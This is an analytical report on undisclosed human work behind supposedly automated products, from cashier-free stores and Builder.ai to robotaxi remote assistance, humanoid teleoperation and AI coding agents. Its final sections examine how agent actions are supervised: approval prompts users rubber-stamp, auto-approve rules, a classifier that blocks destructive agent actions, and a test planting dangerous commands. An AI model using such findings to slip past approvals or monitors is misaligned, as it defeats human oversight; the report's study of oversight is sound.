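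The most quoted number is about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* gives these figures and credits The Information's earlier reporting. A large basket might have needed several reviews and most small ones none, so 700 reviews may not mean 700 reviewed sales, though people often repeat the figure that way. The amount of human work also depends on how long each review took. At 30 seconds each, the reviews for 1,000 sales would have taken about six hours, and at five minutes each, about 58 hours.

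Amazon (2024) responded that reports of "human reviewers watching from afar" were untrue. It said that its staff label and annotate shopping data to improve the models, and that they "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts", which the software produces automatically. Amazon compared this work to the human review common in other AI systems that need to be accurate. It did not say what share of sales its staff reviewed. Amazon had earlier told The Information that it disputed the number of workers in India, but acknowledged that they validated some transactions as well as labelling footage.

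These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Shoppers receive the receipt by email after leaving, so if the software was unsure what someone had taken, a reviewer could have used a recording to decide before the receipt went out. That reviewer would have been helping to complete the sale, and Amazon's statement about live video would still be true. If reviewers looked at the recording only after the receipt had gone out, they were checking finished work. If they were only labelling it for training, they were not helping to run the shop.

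The reported target is some evidence that many of the reviews helped to run the shop. A company that pays for help with difficult sales has a very good reason to limit reviews per 1,000 sales, while a company that needs training data has no obvious reason to do so. DeepLearning.AI also describes the staff as reviewing cases where the system failed. But neither the target nor that description shows when the reviews happened, and the figure is more than four years old.

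A false claim is also harder to identify here than at Nate or Presto. Amazon promoted Just Walk Out as AI, and in September 2023 one of its executives compared the technology to magic, but neither was a statement about staffing. Shoppers who assumed that no person would ever see footage of them were mistaken, and Amazon could have told them more plainly that people might see it. People who believed the account that spread in 2024 were misled into overestimating the human role.

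### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, offered to create apps for customers with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha. It declared insolvency in May 2025, and within days news sites reported that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India. Mousicos (2025), in *AI Chatbot Turns Out to Be 700 Engineers in India*, wrote that the company had reportedly hired them to pose as the chatbot and do its work. A September entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, *Builder.ai Collapses After Falsely Claiming AI Capabilities* (2025), treats it as fact that the company used human labour in place of the AI it advertised.

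The software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer had also repeated the story that Builder.ai faked its AI with 700 engineers, but withdrew it after interviewing former Builder.ai engineers. Its article *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* (2025) reports that about 15 engineers had built a working code generator that used the GPT and Claude language models. The generator planned the code for a task, wrote tests, generated the code and submitted it for review only if the tests passed. The Financial Times traced the story to a post on X by someone with no history of reporting.

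Separately, between 500 and 1,000 outsourced developers in India, Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine, Poland and elsewhere built apps for Builder.ai's customers. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, the number 700 probably came from them. Builder.ai had not always hidden these developers. In a 2021 advertisement, Natasha promised that "me and my network of geeks" would build the customer's app.

The former engineers have a reason to defend the product because they fear the story will damage their careers. But their account is detailed, and a practical argument supports it. A developer might take 10 to 30 minutes to write what a customer asked for, which is far too long for someone pretending to be a chatbot. By 2024 a language model could do the job faster, so hiring 700 people to imitate one would have made no sense.

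This argument refutes the idea that people were typing Natasha's replies, but it leaves open who wrote the apps. Builder.ai was working on more than 500 client apps in 2024, which comes to one or two outsourced developers per app, so people clearly did much of the building. Customers who remembered the "network of geeks" would have expected this, but those who knew only the company's later advertising, which called its code generator an "always-on software development partner", might not have. The Wall Street Journal had already reported in 2019, citing current and former staff, that the company, then called Engineer.ai, exaggerated its use of AI and that people did most of the work.

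The evidence of wrongdoing at Builder.ai in 2025 concerns its reported revenue. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million, and its 2023 sales from $180 million to roughly $45 million. Lenders seized its remaining funds. The earlier figures had misled lenders and investors, and the facts emerged through the revised accounts and the bankruptcy that followed.

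Manhattan prosecutors subpoenaed current and former Builder.ai staff days before the company declared insolvency, Combs (2025) reported in *Subpoenas issued before Builder.ai declared insolvency*. By October, the prosecutors were seeking the former finance chief's communications with the company's auditor in an investigation of possible wire fraud, securities fraud and conspiracy, according to Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025). A 2026 article by the news site Laffaz, *India's ED Files Criminal Complaint Against Builder.ai Founder Sachin Dev Duggal*, mentions no charges from the American investigation. The Indian complaint accuses the founder of money laundering in a separate matter.

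Fraud at an AI company therefore need not involve hidden workers. In another case, in April 2026, a US Attorney's office in New York charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI software for training employees. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes alleged lies to investors and lenders about the company's finances. None of the charges it summarises involves people secretly doing the software's work.

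### A test for deception

Presto's case shows most clearly that the wrong lies in what a company says about its human workers, not in using them. In late 2023 the company changed what it told investors, while workers abroad kept entering orders. The SEC found false and misleading statements only up to May 2023, counted the later disclosures in Presto's favour, and did not object to its use of the workers.

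A statement about an AI product is deceptive about labour if a reasonable customer or investor would conclude from it that people do less of the work than they do, and if knowing the truth could change that person's decision. The same statement can mislead one audience and hardly matter to another. A drive-through customer who gets the right burger may not care who typed the order, but an investor has to, because paying people to type adds to the cost of every order.

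A company that honestly plans to automate its work later can still make false claims about what it automates now. Founders sometimes defend such claims by pointing out, with some justification, that every product starts unfinished and that investors know it. Prosecutors accept that Saniger acquired AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so Nate may have been trying to build what it advertised. Saniger could have told investors that contractors placed the orders for now and that he needed their money to automate the work. But the figure of 93% to 97% was given in answer to a question about the failure rate "today".

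The test covers only deception. A company can disclose all its workers and still underpay them, and much of Gray and Suri's criticism of ghost work is about how platforms treat workers.

A harder case is a service that truthfully calls itself "AI-assisted" but doesn't say how much of the work people do. Suppose two companies accurately describe their invoice processing this way. Typists enter 2 of every 100 invoices at the first company and 98 at the second. At the prices used earlier, 1 cent to run the software on an invoice and $1 to type one, the first company spends $3 on every 100 invoices and the second spends $99.

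Telling customers that people take part, without suggesting how much they do, is not deceptive by itself. A customer who pays a fixed price for each correct invoice may need to know nothing more. An investor can't value either company without knowing what share of the work people do, but leaving that number out doesn't mislead the investor. The second company would be deceptive if it implied that the share was small, for example by telling investors that its typists handle only "edge cases", or by forecasting that costs will barely rise as orders increase.

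Presto's corrections show how little a true statement about human work can reveal if it omits the proportion. In October 2023 the company disclosed that workers at other sites would "enter, review, validate and correct orders" to ensure accuracy, which would have been equally true if they had entered one order in twenty. The analyst who followed the company didn't realise how many orders involved people until November, when Presto wrote that "over 70%" did. That figure covered only the few restaurants testing the newer version. Investors learned in December that people were involved in every order at most locations.

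## Remote assistance behind driverless vehicles and robots

Companies that run driverless vehicles acknowledge that people help the vehicles remotely, but, like Presto in October 2023, they don't say how often. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven of them how often it happens: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. None gave a figure, though they explained in some detail in their letters how the help works.

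### From the car's question to a person's answer

The vehicle normally sends the request for help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gave the example of an Aurora driverless truck requesting help at an unusual road closure. Motional, a robotaxi company, gave the example of a car encountering unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area. Waymo's cars also send requests as a precaution when they could confidently continue without an answer. Passengers in Tesla robotaxis can request help too.

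Software then passes the request to someone who is free. Waymo certifies its assistants for particular kinds of request and sends each request only to someone certified for it. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see what the car is about to do. Motional's staff can see the view from the outside cameras and the car's proposed plan, but can't see or hear the passengers.

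Waymo's remote assistants may only have to check whether a car is empty or clean, which takes very little thought, but they also suggest paths around obstacles. A Motional assistant can approve the car's plan or replace it, for example with two consecutive lane changes to get past a blocked area.

The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, and can accept, delay or reject it. Waymo referred Markey to a video in which an assistant suggests a path and the car waits because a cyclist is about to ride through that path. When the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the assistant proposes rejoining traffic, and the car does so.

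According to Waymo's letter, remote assistants answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an answer arrives. After each request, the assistant returns to a pool and waits for a request from any car in the fleet.

If nobody answers or the connection fails, an Aurora truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway, and a Motional car stops in a safe position. Motional may send someone in person if remote help can't solve the problem.

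### When staff take the controls

Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff do not drive vehicles remotely. Tesla's staff can, as a last resort. An operator may take control of a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets the operator move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. The same operators can also give advice, change the destination, restart the car's system or nudge the car forwards or backwards. Tesla calls them all remote assistance operators, so you can't tell from the job title whether someone advises or drives.

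Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained remote assistant in the United States can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving, though it comes close. In February 2026, the company said nobody had ever used the tool outside training.

Tesla also told Markey that it had run a "fully autonomous" taxi service in Austin since June 2025. The company did not mention in its letter that when the service opened, a Tesla employee rode in the front passenger seat of each car to monitor the driving.

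### Seven companies and fourteen questions

Markey sent his letters on 3 February 2026. The next day, at a Senate hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told him that some of the company's assistants worked overseas, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Later that month, Republican congressman Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's staff in the Philippines, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

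Each letter contained 14 questions, including what the staff may do, where they work, how the company screens and trains them, and any incidents they had contributed to. The question on frequency covered the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's driving plan.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) on 31 March. Its first finding is that companies refused to say how often their vehicles receive remote assistance. It also lists the delay, or latency, in each company's connection between vehicle and assistant, which several companies disclosed only after follow-up questions.

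| Company | Reply on how often staff help | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It "varies" | Not given |
| May Mobility | It keeps changing, can't be compared with other companies' figures, and is confidential | 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Described the kinds of request, but gave no rate | 300 from car to assistant; 80 back |
| Nuro | Withheld details on grounds of security, privacy and confidentiality | 200 |
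| Tesla | Left the question out of its reply, and cited trade secrets for the questions it did not answer | Not given |
| Waymo | The number of requests is "not material" to understanding how the system performs, and the data are a trade secret | Median of 150 in the US and 250 overseas |
| Zoox | Did not address it | 333 at worst |

The companies have the data. Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. May Mobility keeps a database of its assistants' interactions, and Motional measures how long its staff take to connect to a car and resolve a request.

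Motional came closest to an answer. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 only about 6% did, because its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. But these are shares of an unknown total, which would have fallen by almost nine-tenths if requests about other problems had stayed the same, and hardly changed if those requests had grown ninefold.

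Waymo said that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but again did not give the rate. It argued that the raw number is not material, partly because its cars resolve many requests before anyone answers. That is a good reason not to treat every request as an intervention. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the driving plan, and Waymo withheld that too.

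Network delays matter less than Markey's report suggests, at least when remote workers only advise the car. The report cites research indicating that a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds, which could be serious if someone were steering it from the Philippines. But an assistant who takes several seconds to study a picture and answer a question adds far more delay than the network does, and the car has to check the answer against the current scene either way.

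Tesla did not provide this figure, although it would be most useful for Tesla, whose staff may drive the cars directly. Its rules do limit the danger. An operator can start driving only when the car is stationary and the software has checked the quality of the connection. At 10 mph, a car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with assistants outside the United States. About half work in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A specialised American team handles collisions and other emergencies. Waymo requires its assistants in the Philippines to hold a Philippine driving licence and trains them in the road rules where its cars operate. Markey objects that a foreign licence doesn't show knowledge of American rules. The other companies' assistants all hold US licences, except a few at Motional who can't get one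 because of a physical disability.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. An incident in Texas a few weeks before his letters shows where that protection can fail. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

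At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to wait. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and there were no crashes.

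The car had correctly stopped, then drove on because of a person's answer. Checking a suggested path for obstacles would not have prevented this, because the way past the bus was presumably clear and the danger was that a child might step out. The car had requested help because it couldn't interpret the bus's signals on its own. A vehicle can reject advice that contradicts what it detects, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it couldn't resolve itself.

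Markey asks in his report whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection caused the error. The NTSB had already said the assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the error. Investigators have not yet determined the cause. Austin's school district had reported several other Waymos passing stopped buses that school year, and in December 2025, the month before the mistake, Waymo had notified the federal road safety regulator of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles.

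The case also shows a weakness of measuring human work in minutes, because a one-word answer that added almost nothing to the total determined whether the car drove legally.

Assistants also do more than respond to requests from cars. After a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a student in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A count of requests from cars could leave out that phone call.

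### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the 70 as "overseeing" the fleet, but according to Waymo's letter, they do not watch particular cars and only respond to requests.

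The ratio does give an upper limit on human work. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars provided more than 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles a week, so the company paid for less than two minutes of assistants' time per ride, including standby. That is too little for people to have been driving the cars for most of each journey. Keeping 70 people on duty takes roughly 300 full-time jobs, because filling one post day and night takes more than four people working 40 hours a week.

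The figures of 70 assistants and 3,000 cars don't show how often the cars need help, because the assistants could be busy all the time or very little of it. If each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, assistants who were busy every minute of every shift could answer one request for every 3 miles that the fleet drove. If they were busy a tenth of the time, there would be one request every 28 miles, and if they were busy a hundredth of the time, one every 280 miles.

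A company also has to staff for surges in requests. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo later wrote on its blog that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions without working lights that day, but that many cars had requested confirmation at about the same time. The requests piled up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. If Waymo keeps extra people on duty for such events, the number of assistants is an even poorer guide to how much help its cars need on an ordinary day.

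The figure of 43 cars per assistant includes parked and charging cars. If Waymo's cars average 15 mph in service, four million miles a week means that about 1,600 are driving at any moment, or about 23 per assistant. Waymo's count also leaves out the mechanics, cleaners and others who keep the fleet running, who the company says are far more numerous.

As of early December 2026, Waymo, Tesla and Zoox do not appear to have published how often staff help their cars. The count of 70 assistants is still Waymo's most recent.

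### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

Cruise, which General Motors owned, is an exception to this silence, though it commented only after a newspaper had published figures. In October 2023 one of its robotaxis in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. The following month The New York Times reported, citing two people familiar with the operation, that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. It also reported that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle.

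Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied on the web forum Hacker News that the reported rate counted every session a car started, including many that the car resolved before a person looked. He said the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Cruise then told CNBC that a session began every four to five miles, and that one assistant served about 15 to 20 driverless cars.

These numbers are consistent. A car averaging 10 mph takes 27 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, and 2% to 4% of that is about 30 to 65 seconds per session. With 15 to 20 cars each, an assistant would have been in sessions for between 30% and 80% of a shift. The figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle is also compatible with one assistant for 15 or more cars, because it covered operations staff in general and because a workforce spread over several shifts is always larger than the number of people on duty.

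Cruise's figure of 15 to 20 cars per assistant was for driverless cars in operation. The comparable figure for Waymo is closer to the estimate of 23 than to 43, so the difference between the companies is smaller than it first appears. Waymo's cars may still need help much less often than Cruise's did, since its assistants may spend more of their time waiting, but there isn't enough public data to tell.

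General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so Cruise's numbers are out of date and come from a company that was about to leave the business. They still show that an operator can, in a few sentences, state a rate, explain what counts as a session and give the time involved.

### Humanoid robots and the people who operate them

People can also control humanoid robots by teleoperation, the equivalent of remote driving. The operator often wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, and the robot copies the operator's arm and hand movements. When an operator folds a shirt this way, the demonstration shows that the robot's hands are capable of the task, but not that its software could do it.

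Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, has caused this confusion at least twice. In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a video of it folding a shirt. A person's hand was visible at the edge of the picture, moving in step with the robot's, and Musk added in a second post that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously. That October, several Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event in California. Bloomberg reported a few days later that employees had controlled many of their actions remotely. One robot had told a guest who asked that a human was assisting it, but people watching online received no such explanation.

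1X, a Norwegian-American company, was more open about NEO, its home robot. When 1X began taking orders in October 2025, it told customers that its staff could guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. A Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO at the time, and an operator controlled it for every task the reporter saw. Buyers knew that an operator might see inside their homes, but they didn't know how much of the housework the operator would do.

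The arrangement had not changed much by the summer of 2026. Mielnik wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) that the first NEO robots should reach American homes at the end of the year, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and that operators would control them at first. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, also described NEO as a product on sale that is controlled by an operator in a headset.

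1X has been less clear in its videos. In July 2026 it showed NEO's new hands screwing in a light bulb, building with Lego and picking grapes. 钟 (2026), citing an interview in Wired, reported in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. A robot repeating a pre-programmed movement is not being teleoperated, but it may fail if someone moves the light bulb.

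Other makers often don't say whether the robot in a video is acting by itself. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six makers on 28 October, looking for a statement about this in the video or on the maker's page. For all three of its videos, the American company Figure said that the robot was acting by itself. AGIBOT partly labelled its one video. Three videos from Boston Dynamics and one each from Unitree and UBTECH had no such statement. Token Runner couldn't check the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions. No maker said in its videos when a person was steering.

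A missing label doesn't mean someone was operating the robot, and Figure's labels are the company's own claims. But Unitree marks some of its posts "Fully Autonomous", so viewers may reasonably wonder about the unmarked ones. Ten videos are too few to rank the makers.

### Serve's delivery robots

Pavement delivery robots depend on remote driving more openly than robotaxis do. When one is confused or can't move, an operator can take over and steer it (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). In December 2026, Serve Robotics, one of the larger American operators, announced that it was replacing its robots' hand-written navigation rules with software that learns how to move among pedestrians from camera and laser data. Serve reported that early use had cut interventions by a third and raised speeds in difficult, crowded places by more than 50%.

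Like Woowa's figure for Baemin, the cut in interventions is measured against an unpublished level. Its effect on staffing also depends on the unit, such as interventions per mile or per hour, which Rojas doesn't give. Suppose interventions per mile fell by a third, including in crowded places, and robots in those places now travel 50% farther in an hour. Each robot there would then need help as many times an hour as before (⅔ × 1.5 = 1). Each delivery would take less human work, but an operator could not look after more robots in those places. If interventions per hour fell by a third instead, the same operator could look after 50% more robots.

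## What developers of AI agents disclose about autonomy

When a delivery robot gets stuck, it gets help from an operator who works for the company that runs it, whereas a software agent usually gets help from the customer. A programmer who tells a coding agent to repair a website may also approve its commands, answer its questions, stop it when it goes wrong and check the result. The developer doesn't pay for this work, so it has no paid helpers to conceal, but it may leave unclear how little anyone checks the agent's work. Customers also choose the agent's settings, so a developer can document every setting accurately without revealing how people use them.

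### Prompts, triggers and stop buttons

An approval prompt pauses the agent until the user accepts or rejects a proposed action, such as deleting a file. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks less often because it works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the user's computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex can by default read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands inside the sandbox without asking. It needs permission to go further, for example to connect to the internet. Two agents could therefore do the same work with very different numbers of prompts.

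Auto-approve is a setting that lets an agent act without asking its user to confirm each step. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, offers three permission levels, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026). Default Approvals shows confirmation prompts. Bypass Approvals removes them, but the agent can still stop to ask the user a question. Autopilot is meant to keep the agent working until the task is complete.

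Users can also approve a whole class of actions in advance. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written such a rule, and many of the rules covered any command that starts a Python program. A Python program can do almost anything on a computer, so these rules remove most of the protection. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had done the same. These users were nominally in a mode that requires approval but would have seen few prompts.

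Agents that operate a web browser tend to ask for approval only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Staufer and colleagues found that five of the 30 agents in their AI Agent Index had a watch mode, in which the user follows critical actions live. A watch mode lets users supervise an agent, but its availability doesn't show that they do.

A business can use an event trigger to start an agent automatically whenever an email arrives or a database record changes. HubSpot, which sells software for sales and marketing teams, requires approval by default when a customer sets up one of its Breeze agents, but an agent started by an automatic trigger can run in the background without approval.

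Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others, including HubSpot's, run autonomously but had no documented stop control. On some business platforms, the customer's only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Two of the browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, gave users no easy way to steer a task while it was running.

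### What the AI Agent Index found

The Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, describes products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Seven of the researchers used public information to fill in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all. They sent each developer a draft on 12 December and allowed about four weeks for corrections. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 made substantive comments. The period included Christmas and New Year, so the low response rate is weak evidence that developers had something to hide.

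The table gives the researchers' findings for each type of product. The autonomy levels come from Feng and colleagues and run from 1 (the user as operator) to 5 (the user as observer).

| Type of product | Agents | Autonomy level | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Mostly 1 to 3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
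| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 while the customer designs them, 3 to 5 once they run | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The researchers assigned these levels from documents, without testing the agents, and the ranges are wide. They placed Claude Code between Level 1 and Level 4, because it is close to a simple chatbot when it only drafts a plan and far more autonomous when auto-approve is on. A buyer can learn from this range what the product permits, but not the level at which most customers use it.

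Across all six categories, 227 of the 1,350 fields were empty in the paper's latest version. The University of Cambridge's press release for the Index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, still has an earlier count of 198. Gaps were most common in the categories on safety and on how agents interact with the rest of the web, and 135 of the 240 safety fields were empty. Developers disclosed more about approvals and other controls, but the Index has no field for how often users approve, reject or interrupt an agent's actions.

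Staufer and colleagues report that four agents have their own system cards, which are documents developers publish on a system's capabilities, tests and risks. The four are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents had "frontier levels of autonomy", and developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only these four.

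The count of four may be too high, since elsewhere in the paper Staufer and colleagues say that only two agents, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, have a dedicated system card. Their entry for Claude Code refers to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Claude Code can run on. The distinction between a system card for a model and one for an agent matters because the same model can behave quite differently once a developer gives it tools, a memory and permission to act.

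### Anthropic's figures on use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the fullest public account of how people use agents. It draws on Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and on the company's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude models. In the API data, Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls, such as a file edit or a sent message. To protect privacy, Anthropic had Claude read and classify most of this material, and its researchers checked the results against internal data where they could.

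Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A slow agent scores well because its turns take longer, just as the delivery robot needs help less often per hour because it moves slowly. Anthropic had recently released a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If producing output took up all of a 45-minute turn, the fast mode would do the same work in 18 minutes, and the agent would look less autonomous.

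The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that users were trusting the models more over time, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. As further evidence it cites an estimate by the research group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but that estimate is for a 50% success rate. A programmer who needs the code to work has good reason to check in long before tasks reach a length where the agent fails half the time, so ordinary caution explains some of the apparent gap.

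Anthropic found from Claude Code's settings that people who had used it fewer than 50 times turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. It interprets the increase as trust that builds with experience. That is plausible, but the experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have been readier to let the agent run from the start. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

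Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons users interrupted only partly support this. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% to users already having enough help to continue alone. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes users failed to notice.

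Counting only user interruptions leaves out the times when the agent stops on its own to ask the user something. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, so interruptions made up less than half of the times a person could redirect the work. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches.

Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Over the same months, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, with Claude judging both the difficulty and the success. This is the kind of intervention rate that the robotaxi companies refused to give Senator Markey. However, a session can be any length, so the figure would have fallen if staff had begun to split their work into shorter sessions, even if they intervened just as often.

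Anthropic had Claude review 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from its API, along with context such as the customer's instructions and the conversation so far. Claude classified 73% of the calls as having some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but that it sometimes reported a person where there was none. An agent that screens messages for abuse, for example, handles text written by people who aren't steering it. The true share of calls with visible human involvement is therefore probably below 73%. But a customer's employees may review the agent's work in software that Anthropic can't see, and counting that review would raise the share. The figure is also a share of calls rather than of agents, so a coding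 agent that edits files 500 times is 100 times as likely to appear in the sample as an agent that books a table in five steps.

In June 2026 Anthropic published a second study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. An autonomy coefficient for these sessions would be about 0.3 if it counted only planning and 0.8 if it counted only execution. The study excludes sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Human involvement is likely to be lowest in those sessions.

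### Claude Code's change of default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team customers to approve Claude Code's actions. New sessions now start in auto mode unless the customer or an administrator has chosen otherwise. An AI classifier checks each proposed action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

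In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic explains the decision and is unusually frank about how people used the old system. Users had approved 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that people weren't reading them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with the prompts switched off.

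In an experiment Anthropic also ran, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

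The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at their jobs. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it found that auto-mode users on business plans produced about 25% more finished code changes. Still, the catch rate would have to be several times higher in real work for the prompts to count as reliable supervision. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with planted errors in this way, and recording how long they take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

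Anthropic's solution was to have software do the approving. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, address the same problem but want developers to help people pay attention. They point out that users have to pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces more material than anyone can follow. They propose deliberate pauses at important moments, displays that help users catch up on what the agent is doing, and rotating supervisors before they tire. They also warn that people who rarely intervene lose the skill to do so. If this is right, a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands could leave users less able to catch the other 11%.

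The change makes Anthropic's February figures hard to update. Users previously had to choose full auto-approve, so how often they used it was some evidence of their trust. A session without manual approvals may now mean only that the user kept the default settings. Human approvals per session must also have fallen sharply in August, whether or not the model improved.

At first, auto mode remained optional for large companies and for customers who use Claude Code through the API. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps as well, and would email large companies' administrators before switching those companies over.

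### Figures from OpenAI and Microsoft

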